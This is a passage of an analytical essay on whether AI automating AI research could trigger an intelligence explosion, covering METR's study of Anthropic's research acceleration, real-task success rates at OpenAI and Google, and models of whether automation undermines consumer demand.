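Only two of the nine results fall within Naam's range. In the last one, the loop is already strong enough. That result uses a tenfold rate, Epoch AI's published estimate covering every stage of training. The tenfold column probably exaggerates, though, because research effort has also grown faster lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

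Another correction favours Naam. Survey respondents report on their own work, but research effort also includes experiments, which don't multiply when people work faster. If people's work and experiments contribute equally, doubling people's productivity multiplies total effort by only 1.4, and the middle column then gives 7.3. Naam's range is therefore reasonable if METR's survey is more accurate than Anthropic's, but too pessimistic if Anthropic's staff were right.

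All of these figures are averages since early 2025, but an explosion would depend on what the latest models add. If the fourfold gain is real and half of it on a logarithmic scale (a doubling) came with the last four points, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

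### Harder ideas and crowded research

In *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas compared AI progress with what companies spent on research. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it had cost more than the last. They also estimated a model of AI research that feeds on itself and concluded that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

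A rising cost per unit of progress suggests that b is above zero, as it is in nearly every industry economists have studied, but it doesn't show whether b is larger than a. Even in the example that explodes within eleven months, each doubling needs 41% more research effort than the last to keep the same pace, so a company that paid people to do the work would see its costs climb steadily. Equal steps on the ECI also need ever more computing power, whether or not ideas get harder to find.

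More agents might also raise research effort less than proportionally. Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many AI agents in parallel solves more problems faster but helps much less with harder ones, and that the gains may even stop. If he is right, a is small. If a thousand times as many agents made research only ten times faster, a would be one third. With b = 0.5, each doubling would then take 12% longer than the last.

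An experiment by METR suggests the same. METR gave agents a budget to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human programmers also compete. Each 1% improvement by people cost roughly $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and his co-authors compare this to picking the low apples from a tree. The agents' results come from a single run, so newer agents or better instructions might achieve more.

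Results from larger groups of agents are more encouraging. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes how OpenAI began training models alongside other agents, with tools to message each other. In September 2026, the company announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Earlier attempts to make agents cooperate had mostly failed, so older measurements of how well they work together may be out of date. But one solved problem doesn't show how much worse 1,000 agents would have done, and estimating *a* requires that comparison.

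### The case for an explosion

Fully automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models, according to a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others, as reported in InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Years of progress might then take months. Limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could prevent such an explosion, the paper adds.

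Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the argument about returns at the research organisation Forethought. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they concluded that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, even if no one adds computing power. They think a could well exceed b in the formula.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, added two more loops. AI can help design better chips, and it can raise economic output, which pays for more chips and research. Because these loops reinforce one another, economic growth can become explosive even if software alone would not make it so. If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, the threshold for explosive growth would be only 13%. In a simulation where AI does all software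 research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

Chip research has an outsized effect in this model because its returns have been so high. Based on the figures for Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew about five times as fast as chip research effort, whereas software efficiency grew about as fast as software research effort. The four economists calculate that automating a task in chip research brings an explosion about ten times closer than automating a task in the production of ordinary goods. In practice, a better design helps only after a manufacturer has produced the chips.

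The 13% threshold rests on a strong assumption, which the economists acknowledge in their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly 1, so the tasks that only people can do never hold back the rest. If tasks are harder to substitute, growth trails off, as in Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links. The economists reply that an explosion is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This is mathematically true, but the outcome then depends on the pace of automation, which the model does not predict.

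The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to expect it to be fast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, which Smith quotes at length, he recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Patel thinks AI improves this quickly wherever a computer can check answers and models can practise thousands of times, and that AI research is such a field. Persistence and the ability to combine ideas from neighbouring areas also help in AI research, and he considers these the strengths of current models.

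Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work each week as a human, because today's models work ten times faster and never stop. A 168-hour week at ten times the speed is 42 times a normal 40-hour week, so his figure is only slightly high. But it measures hours of thinking rather than progress. If computing power for experiments stayed fixed, then with equal weights, 50 times as much work would give about seven times the effort at an elasticity of 1 and less than twice the effort at an elasticity of 0.5.

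The comparison with mathematics is also weakest where research depends most on experiments. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, but finding out whether a new training method works on the largest models may take a very expensive run. Small tests are not always a good guide. Cunningham and his co-authors cite evidence that software progress has been faster at large scale (about 2.5-fold a year) than at small scale (1.5-fold). If the best ideas only help in large training runs, software progress will stall when those runs stop growing. But they also suggest that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because their budgets were growing, and might look for others if computing power stopped growing.

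Robin Hanson doubts that skill at mathematics and programming would carry over to other work. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, he compares AI companies to a nation that trained its people mainly in mathematics and tried to live by selling mathematical advice. This is a good objection to forecasts of explosive economic growth but a weaker one to forecasts of a software explosion, which only requires AI to be good at AI research. Cunningham and his co-authors consider this kind of narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Software efficiency could then improve rapidly while most of the economy changed little, although a narrow system might also discover a method that makes models learn everything faster.

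### Which parameter decides each argument

Naam's conclusion depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research. He also argued in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating, a claim that METR disputes in its later study of Anthropic. Garicano and Imas's argument rules out an explosion only if b, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is larger than a.

Eth and Davidson's argument requires *a* to exceed *b* and researchers to be able to make up for a shortage of experiments. The wider economic model requires less from software, but AI must take over human tasks faster than the remaining ones slow growth. Patel's argument depends on how much computing it takes to check an idea. If a small test is enough, AI research resembles mathematics and a thousand researchers can work at once. If checking an idea requires a full-sized training run, most of them will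 be waiting for chips.

The elasticity between researchers and experiments matters to nearly all of these arguments, but Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers about it from the same 27 observations. Better estimates would need figures that AI companies rarely publish, such as how they divide computing power between experiments, final training runs and AI agents doing research. Cunningham and his co-authors found no public data on the agents' share of research spending.

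## Whether AI has sped up AI research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

AI companies keep most figures on how AI affects their research to themselves, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released some in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic let METR study its internal records. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers use AI. OpenAI and Google published how often AI completes real tasks from their own research. Naam used those figures to estimate that AI is reliable only on tasks that take a person 9 to 16 minutes.

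The two findings can both be true because they measure different things, although an assistant that often fails at an hour's work seems unlikely to double the pace of a whole company's research.

### What a point on the capability index means

METR's result uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which Epoch AI estimates both how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. In simplified form,

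score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·(C − D)))

where the score is the share of a benchmark that a model solves, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty solves half of it. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, Epoch AI can place an old model that took easy tests and a new one that took hard tests on a single scale. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. GPT-5, for example, has a score of 150.

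The best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a rate of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the average since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before April 2024. So the best public models began to improve faster in 2024 and have kept roughly the same pace since.

Most people in this debate call a constant yearly gain in ECI points exponential progress, even though it plots as a straight line. One reason is that each extra point multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by a constant factor, much as Elo points do in chess. The other is a rule of thumb, described by Naam, that about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested. If the rule still holds for newer models, fifteen points a year would mean three doublings, or tasks eight times as long. Doubling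 the slope of the line would mean six doublings a year, or tasks 64 times as long, so even a modest-looking bend in the line would imply a very large change in task length.

### METR's study of Anthropic

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, staff numbers and improvements in algorithms. It also saw how much code employees produced, what the company spent on running AI agents, and how staff rated AI's help. It interviewed about 15 employees. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

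The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This result depends a good deal on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that, from public models alone, someone could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at the old rate. METR also had scores for three newer models that finished training between July and October, and these made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4.

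Anthropic had published lower estimates in its system cards, the documents that describe how a developer tested a model. The table compares these estimates with METR's.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
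| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3–3) |

The three sources behind the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 are not fully independent, because METR and Anthropic both used Anthropic's data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models.

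The confidence interval is also too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR had to assume how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks, and other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. After weighing all the evidence, most of the team settled on roughly a doubling.

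The result is somewhat more convincing because METR had little reason to look for a doubling. The team had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since returns to research diminish and so much progress depends on compute. Zvi writes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Whether Anthropic was only catching up

A company that trails its competitors can improve faster than they do by using methods that others have already shown to work. In the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be ahead of the trend, Todd raised this possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic's ECI scores had lagged before, so the company might just have caught up. Naam makes the same objection to METR's later figure.

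The best evidence that a slow start explains much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration comes from METR's own analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. If the difference comes mostly from the earlier period, Anthropic used to improve at about three quarters (1.4/1.9) of the industry's pace, and much of the apparent doubling comes from that slow start. METR listed an unusually slow period between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

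Even so, catching up would not explain why Anthropic now improves 1.4 times as fast as the combined trend, or continued growth at that rate once Anthropic has no leader left to copy. The public ECI frontier shows no such acceleration so far, but it leaves out models that companies use internally for months.

METR's other main doubt is about the benchmarks, which mostly contain well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, so the index may exaggerate progress on work that is harder to judge. But METR also noted that the AECI had sometimes understated improvements in practical use and that some growth rates had recently risen further.

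### How METR arrived at 80%

METR's central estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If Anthropic is now moving twice as fast as before, then without AI's help it would be moving about 1.2 times as fast.

The first step towards this estimate was to rule out training compute as the cause of the faster rise in scores. Anthropic's compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could have made scores rise faster only if its own growth had sped up.

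Cunningham and colleagues estimated that tripling training compute adds about seven ECI points. If Anthropic's earlier pace was 15 points a year, it gained 13.5 extra points in the year after October 2025. By a rough calculation, that would take about eight times as much compute on top of the usual growth. In the spring, Todd thought Anthropic might have increased compute by an unusually large amount for Claude Mythos Preview, which cost customers about five times as much as its predecessor. An extra fivefold increase would be worth about ten points, so extra compute was a serious rival explanation for the acceleration. The acceleration would then have been temporary, since a company cannot repeat such an increase every few months. METR saw the training records and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

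That leaves AI assistance, hiring, and whatever else made the research more productive. METR had no formula for dividing the gain among them, and the 80% is its subjective estimate. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew during 2026.

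Staff surveys suggest much larger effects but are poor evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much the best internal model increased their productivity. The average answer in October was 12 times, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already raised questions about an earlier survey, including what exactly employees were asked and how long they spent answering.

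Reported gains depend heavily on how the question is worded. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but a median threefold gain in speed. The difference may arise because people use AI to do many small jobs they would otherwise have left undone. METR's own staff, who knew of past studies in which workers overestimated AI's help, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

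### Compute for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this brings AI's share below half. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas worth testing, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for the tests. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

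software progress ∝ L^0.55 · E^0.45

Here L is research labour, from people and AI together, and E is compute for experiments. For labour alone to double the pace of progress, L would have to rise 3.5-fold. If E rises in proportion to L, each only has to double, and labour then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of the additional labour came from new employees, so AI would account for less than 55%.

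Whether this contradicts METR depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the extra compute nor the faster researchers, and METR's 80% could still be right. Tadepalli's accounting is more useful for a forecast because it separates out the part of the faster pace that Anthropic can sustain only by running ever larger experiments.

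Anthropic's figures on code give a rough idea of how much L has grown. The company says its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if each line was as good and as concise as before. For instance, if code and all other work contribute equally, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times the output. But AI-written code may well be wordier than human-written code, and Kwa presents the estimate as his own opinion, which some of his colleagues dispute. Even if he is right, under Greenblatt's formula doubling labour makes progress only 46% faster while compute for experiments stays fixed.

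### What Anthropic withheld

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might hold back further progress. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where they depended on redacted material, but it acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement far more than they should have to.

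Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is plausible, since any competitor would value a method that doubles the pace of research. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, but it isn't obvious whether that gave it a reason to make the speedup look larger or smaller, because a faster pace appeals to investors but also alarms regulators.

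An earlier document shows how the public account can differ from the private one. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic treats a doubling of its pace as a warning threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

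In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's evidence in its May review of the previous risk report. It found that the staff survey was little help in judging the level of risk, partly because the sample was too small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, including how it stands in relation to its safety policy.

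### Success rates on real research tasks

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in September. It reported the share of its internal research tasks that AI completed each month from January to July, grouped by task length. In November, it extended the series and revised its method. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam's 80% horizons for these tasks were 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He used the models' ECI scores to estimate what METR's method would give, assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points. The resulting horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which implies about nine and six hours.

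The OpenAI figure already includes an adjustment in AI's favour. Some tasks failed because a researcher gave unclear instructions or asked for something impossible, or because a software tool broke. Naam raised the success rates to allow for this, which lengthened the horizon.

The adjustment is reasonable, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to it. Suppose 15% of tasks fail for such reasons, regardless of length. With the steepness of METR's usual curve (a β of 0.86), the 80% horizon shrinks to a fifth of its length and the 50% horizon to about two-thirds. A small error in the estimated share of impossible tasks could therefore change Naam's 16 minutes considerably.

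### Whether the horizons are comparable

METR found that contractors new to a project take much longer than insiders, and the companies' tasks come from researchers who know their own systems. Naam accepts that this difference may be as much as tenfold. Correcting for a full tenfold difference would reduce his gaps from 33 and 41 times to about three and four times. If horizons double every four months, the corrected gaps amount to a delay of seven or eight months, compared with about 20 months for the uncorrected gaps.

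The gap between benchmarks and real tasks is still large at a 50% success rate, but about a third smaller than at 80%. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, which puts their 50% horizon a little above two hours, or about eight times Naam's 80% horizon. METR's 50% horizons are only four to six times as long as its 80% ones. If the ratio is five, the benchmark estimate of nine hours at 80% becomes about 45 hours at 50%, roughly 20 times the figure for OpenAI's real tasks. AI seems to fail at short real tasks more often than its performance on long ones would suggest, which would make sense if many failures come from unclear requests and missing context.

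Naam also argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. But OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. With METR's usual β, that corresponds to a horizon 3.4 times as long, or a doubling about every four months, which is close to the benchmark trend. Both findings could be right if most of the gain came before June, or if models got better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

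Researchers also choose which tasks to give to AI, and they are likely to choose harder work of the same length as models improve. Success rates could therefore stay level even while the models get much better. A benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks stay the same, but those tasks leave out the judgement and confusion of ordinary work.

For these reasons, the real-task figures can't simply replace METR's horizons, but they are the better guide to the length of research job a company can give to AI without supervision.

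### How unreliable assistants can speed up research

An AI that often fails can still save a great deal of time if people can check its work quickly. Suppose a researcher's day consists of 15-minute tasks, and AI gets 80% of them right. Checking each result takes three minutes, and redoing a failure takes the full 15. The average task then takes the researcher

3 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 minutes

so the work goes 2.5 times as fast. Now suppose the same AI had to complete 32 such tasks in a row, a full day's work, with nobody checking and each failure independent of the others. It would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. This AI has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about what Naam found at OpenAI, and it could still make its users much more productive.

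METR heard something similar at Anthropic, where staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. They also saw early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. Naam notes that Anthropic has not published success rates as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's study did not cover OpenAI or Google, so the detailed success rates come from OpenAI and the staff accounts from Anthropic.

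The researcher in the example saves time because checking is quick. If each check took 12 minutes instead of three, the average task would take 15 minutes and the researcher would save nothing. Code that either runs or crashes is quick to check, but a mistake in choosing the next experiment may show up only after weeks of work.

Company figures on AI's share of the work need care for the same reason. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027 and that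 this research will be almost fully automated by the end of that year. But the share cannot exceed 100%, so it has to level off, and the last tasks to automate are probably the hardest to check.

METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Human attention could be another limit. If someone spent three minutes checking every 15-minute task, even an AI that never failed would speed up the work only fivefold. To go further, researchers would have to leave most results unchecked, and they can't safely do that with an AI that fails at one short task in five.

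## Whether automation destroys the demand that pays for it

Even if AI research meets no obstacle of its own, someone still has to buy what AI produces. Most people's spending money comes from wages, so a technology that replaces workers may also remove the consumer demand for its products. In *The Lights in the Tunnel*, the software entrepreneur Martin Ford (2009) argued that automation could limit itself this way, halting technological progress long before anything like a singularity.

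In 2026, two researchers published a model in which competing firms automate until they damage their own market. It supports Ford's claim that automation reduces demand, but not his conclusion that lower demand will then limit automation, because a firm with shrinking sales can have as much reason as ever to buy AI.

### Ford's technology paradox

Ford's argument has five steps, and ordinary economic statistics can check three of them.

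1. Machines far less intelligent than people learn to do most routine jobs, which use only a fraction of a person's abilities. (This is a claim about technology. Tests of AI on real work can check it.)
2. The workers they replace cannot find other jobs. (Economic claim, checkable in figures on unemployment and earnings.)
3. Consumer demand falls, because wages are how most people get money to spend, and those who still have jobs save more out of fear. (Economic claim, checkable in consumer spending and saving.)
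4. Investors stop paying for new technology because they expect too few customers. (Economic claim, checkable in investment and research budgets.)
5. Progress slows or stops before truly intelligent machines arrive. (This is a prediction about technology, and it follows only if progress depends on that investment.)

In this way, Ford wrote, technology could "essentially kill itself off". The paradox depends on routine jobs being automated first, because this needs much less advanced machines than the most ambitious technologies, which he expected to require trillions of dollars of investment. *The Lights in the Tunnel* includes a scenario in which three quarters of American workers are unemployed by 2089, according to *Imagining a future when machines have all the jobs* (2013). Ford wanted governments to prevent this by paying people an income that no longer depended on a job. Education would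 be one of the main ways to increase that income.

He admitted that he was offering a hypothesis without much evidence, but said that if he had to bet, he would say the economy was already close to the point where automation would make long-term growth difficult. That bet failed, and American unemployment fell from 10% in October 2009 to 3.6% ten years later. But the failure is stronger evidence against his timing than against the mechanism he proposed, because the machines of the 2010s could not do most routine jobs.

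### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why firms might keep automating even when they can see their customers disappearing.

Suppose ten identical firms sell to the same customers, who include their own workers. Each worker earns $50,000 a year, and an AI system can do the same job for $30,000. A worker who loses a job recovers 40% of the old wage, from new work or from benefits, and would have spent 90% of the lost income on what the ten firms sell. Each replaced worker therefore lowers the firms' total sales by

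ℓ = λ·(1 − η)·w = 0.9 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $27,000

where w is the wage, η the share of it that the worker recovers, and λ the share of income that workers spend on the firms' products.

The firm that replaces the worker saves $20,000. The $27,000 of lost sales is spread evenly over all ten firms, so this firm loses only $2,700 and comes out $17,300 ahead. The other nine together lose $24,300. If every firm replaces one worker, each saves $20,000 but loses $27,000 in sales, so each ends up $7,000 worse off.

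Knowing this doesn't help the firms, because one that refuses to automate still loses $2,700 whenever a rival automates, and saves nothing itself. Automating is the better choice whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated.

The model also allows for jobs that are harder to automate. Let the extra cost of fitting AI into the firm rise steadily from nothing for the easiest job to k for the hardest. Each firm then automates a share of its jobs equal to

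(s − ℓ/N)/k

where s is the saving per job and N the number of firms. The share that would give the firms the highest joint profit is

(s − ℓ)/k

The table shows the change in profit per original job, compared with no automation. It sets k at $40,000 and keeps the other figures from the example.

| Cost of AI per job | Share each firm automates | Best share for all ten | Profit change if they compete | Profit change if they cooperate |
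|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 43% | 0% | −$6,800 | $0 |
| $15,000 | 81% | 20% | −$6,600 | +$800 |
| $5,000 | 100% | 45% | −$2,000 | +$4,100 |
| $0 | 100% | 58% | +$3,000 | +$6,600 |

Competing firms always automate too much for their own good, but they lose most when AI is only moderately cheaper than people. If AI cost nothing, they would earn more than before, despite the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the gap between the share of work firms automate and the share that would be best for them collectively would widen if AI also produced more than a person. Each firm would then hope to take customers from its rivals, but the gains cancel out when all of them try.

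More competitors make the problem worse, since each bears a smaller part of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear all of them and would automate only as far as was profitable after counting them. This result holds only if workers spend much of their income on their own industry's products, which few do. An insurer with no competitors would lose little revenue if its former clerks stopped buying insurance. The 90% figure makes sense only if the ten firms represent the whole economy. In a real economy with millions of firms, each one's share of the loss is close to zero.

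### Which remedies change a firm's decision

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested six remedies by asking whether each would change what a firm gains from automating one more job. A tax on automation would reduce that gain directly. In the example, the right rate is $24,300 per job, the amount that automating the job costs the firm's nine rivals. The firm would then lose $7,000 by automating, so it would keep the worker. The tax would be hard to collect because officials would have to count automated jobs, and firms might move the work abroad.

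Retraining can also help by raising the wages people earn afterwards. Once replaced workers recover more than 56% of their old pay, the ten firms gain from automating the easiest jobs, and at 100% one firm's interest no longer conflicts with everyone's. Past layoffs suggest that 40% is pessimistic. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs at struggling firms had lasting earnings losses of about 25%. But those workers could look for employers that still needed people like them, and there might be far fewer such employers after a broad wave of automation.

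Giving workers a share of profits narrows the gap but doesn't close it. An agreement among the firms would fail because each could gain by breaking it. A tax on profits doesn't change a firm's decision to automate, because it takes the same fraction of profit either way. A universal basic income doesn't change the decision either, because it raises sales by a fixed amount.

That verdict on basic income concerns excessive automation, but Ford was worried about falling consumer demand, which a basic income would still support. To replace $27,000 of lost spending, a government would have to give $30,000 to people who spend 90% of it. This could break Ford's loop even if firms kept automating too much.

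### Where the $30,000 goes

The firm in the example pays $30,000 to an AI company, which spends it on staff, electricity, chips and buildings or keeps it as profit. The money therefore becomes someone's income, but in the model it disappears. The $20,000 saving goes to the firm's owners or, through lower prices, to its customers.

Other people therefore receive the whole $50,000 that used to be the worker's wage. If they spend or invest 54% of it, they replace the missing $27,000. If the worker's recovered $20,000 comes from benefits instead of a new job, someone has to pay for them. If the same people pay, they have only $30,000 left and must spend or invest 90% of it.

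In an extension of the model, owners spend part of their profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that this cannot solve the problem when lost sales exceed the saving, because owners would have to spend more than they gained (135% of the $20,000 in the example). But the calculation leaves out the $30,000. Leaving it out is fair for a single industry that buys its AI from outside, since chip makers spend little of their income on that industry's products, but it is wrong for the economy as a whole.

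The $27,000 in lost sales is also less alarming than it sounds, because it comes from lower prices. Every firm in the basic model keeps producing the same quantity, and the price falls until customers have bought all of it. This hurts the firms but lets buyers as a group get the same goods for less. The paper counts the money that owners and workers lose, but not the buyers' gain. Ford's argument only works if goods go unsold and firms cut production.

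### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a widely read essay from February 2026, describes such a slump in a fictional memo dated June 2028. James Van Geelen, the firm's founder, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah wrote it (Brady, 2026). In the story, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies respond to weak sales by buying more AI. By 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38% (Fortune, 2026). Citrini introduced the essay as "a scenario, not a prediction", and Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) called it speculative, but several software and finance shares still fell.

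The essay uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replied in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone. In the essay's scenario, labour's share of income falls from 56% to 46%, and the other ten percentage points go to owners of capital, who either consume or save them. Their savings can pay for building data centres, which also creates demand.

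The accounting identity rules out Ghost GDP but not a slump. It also held throughout the Great Depression. If owners want to save more than firms want to invest, production and incomes fall until the two amounts match, and the accounts balance at a lower level of income.

Albrecht also thinks lower prices would limit the fall in demand. When AI makes a service cheaper, customers can buy more of it or spend the savings on something else. The trading firm Citadel Securities argued similarly, in a report that Fortune quotes, that the scenario works only if wages collapse and owners leave their income unspent. In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, Noah Smith objected that the Citrini essay has no explicit economic model, so readers cannot tell why its economy crashes. He could think of two vaguely plausible ways for AI to cause a crash, but considered neither very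 likely.

Albrecht also argues from comparative advantage. Suppose AI is 100 times as good as a person at writing code and ten times as good at care work. To do one hour's worth of human care work, it has to give up ten hours' worth of human coding, while a person gives up only one. It is therefore more efficient to leave the care work to people. This argument holds as long as AI capacity is scarce, but it doesn't determine how well the work pays. The worker in the layoff example could keep the job by accepting $30,000, but would then spend $18,000 less than before, so demand would still fall.

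### How owners and central banks could prevent a slump

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, built a model in which production really can fall. Workers spend everything they earn, rich owners save much of their income, and wages adjust slowly. Labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people still do. If J is the share that machines do, workers earn and spend (1 − J) of output, and other spending has to cover the rest. Ignoring a small cost of changing investment plans, this gives

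output = (owners' consumption + investment) / J

Suppose machines do 40% of tasks, and owners' consumption and investment total 40. Output is then 100. If the machines' share rises to 50% and that spending stays at 40, output falls to 80, even though the economy can now produce more. To keep output at 100, owners' consumption and investment would have to rise by a quarter.

Whether automation destroys the demand that pays for it depends largely on the central bank. If the bank does nothing, firms expect weak sales and invest less, which deepens the slump. If it sets interest rates so that everyone who wants a job has one, investment leads a boom. Workers receive a smaller share of output, but output grows so much that they eventually consume more than before.

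Fornaro and Wolf see two difficulties for the central bank. At first, real wages have to fall to keep people employed, and since wages in dollars are slow to fall, prices have to rise. Later, weak spending by workers may push the necessary interest rate below zero, lower than the central bank can set it. Employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour would ease both problems by making workers cheaper to employ and leaving them with more to spend. Fornaro and Wolf argue that policy could determine whether there is a slump or a boom.

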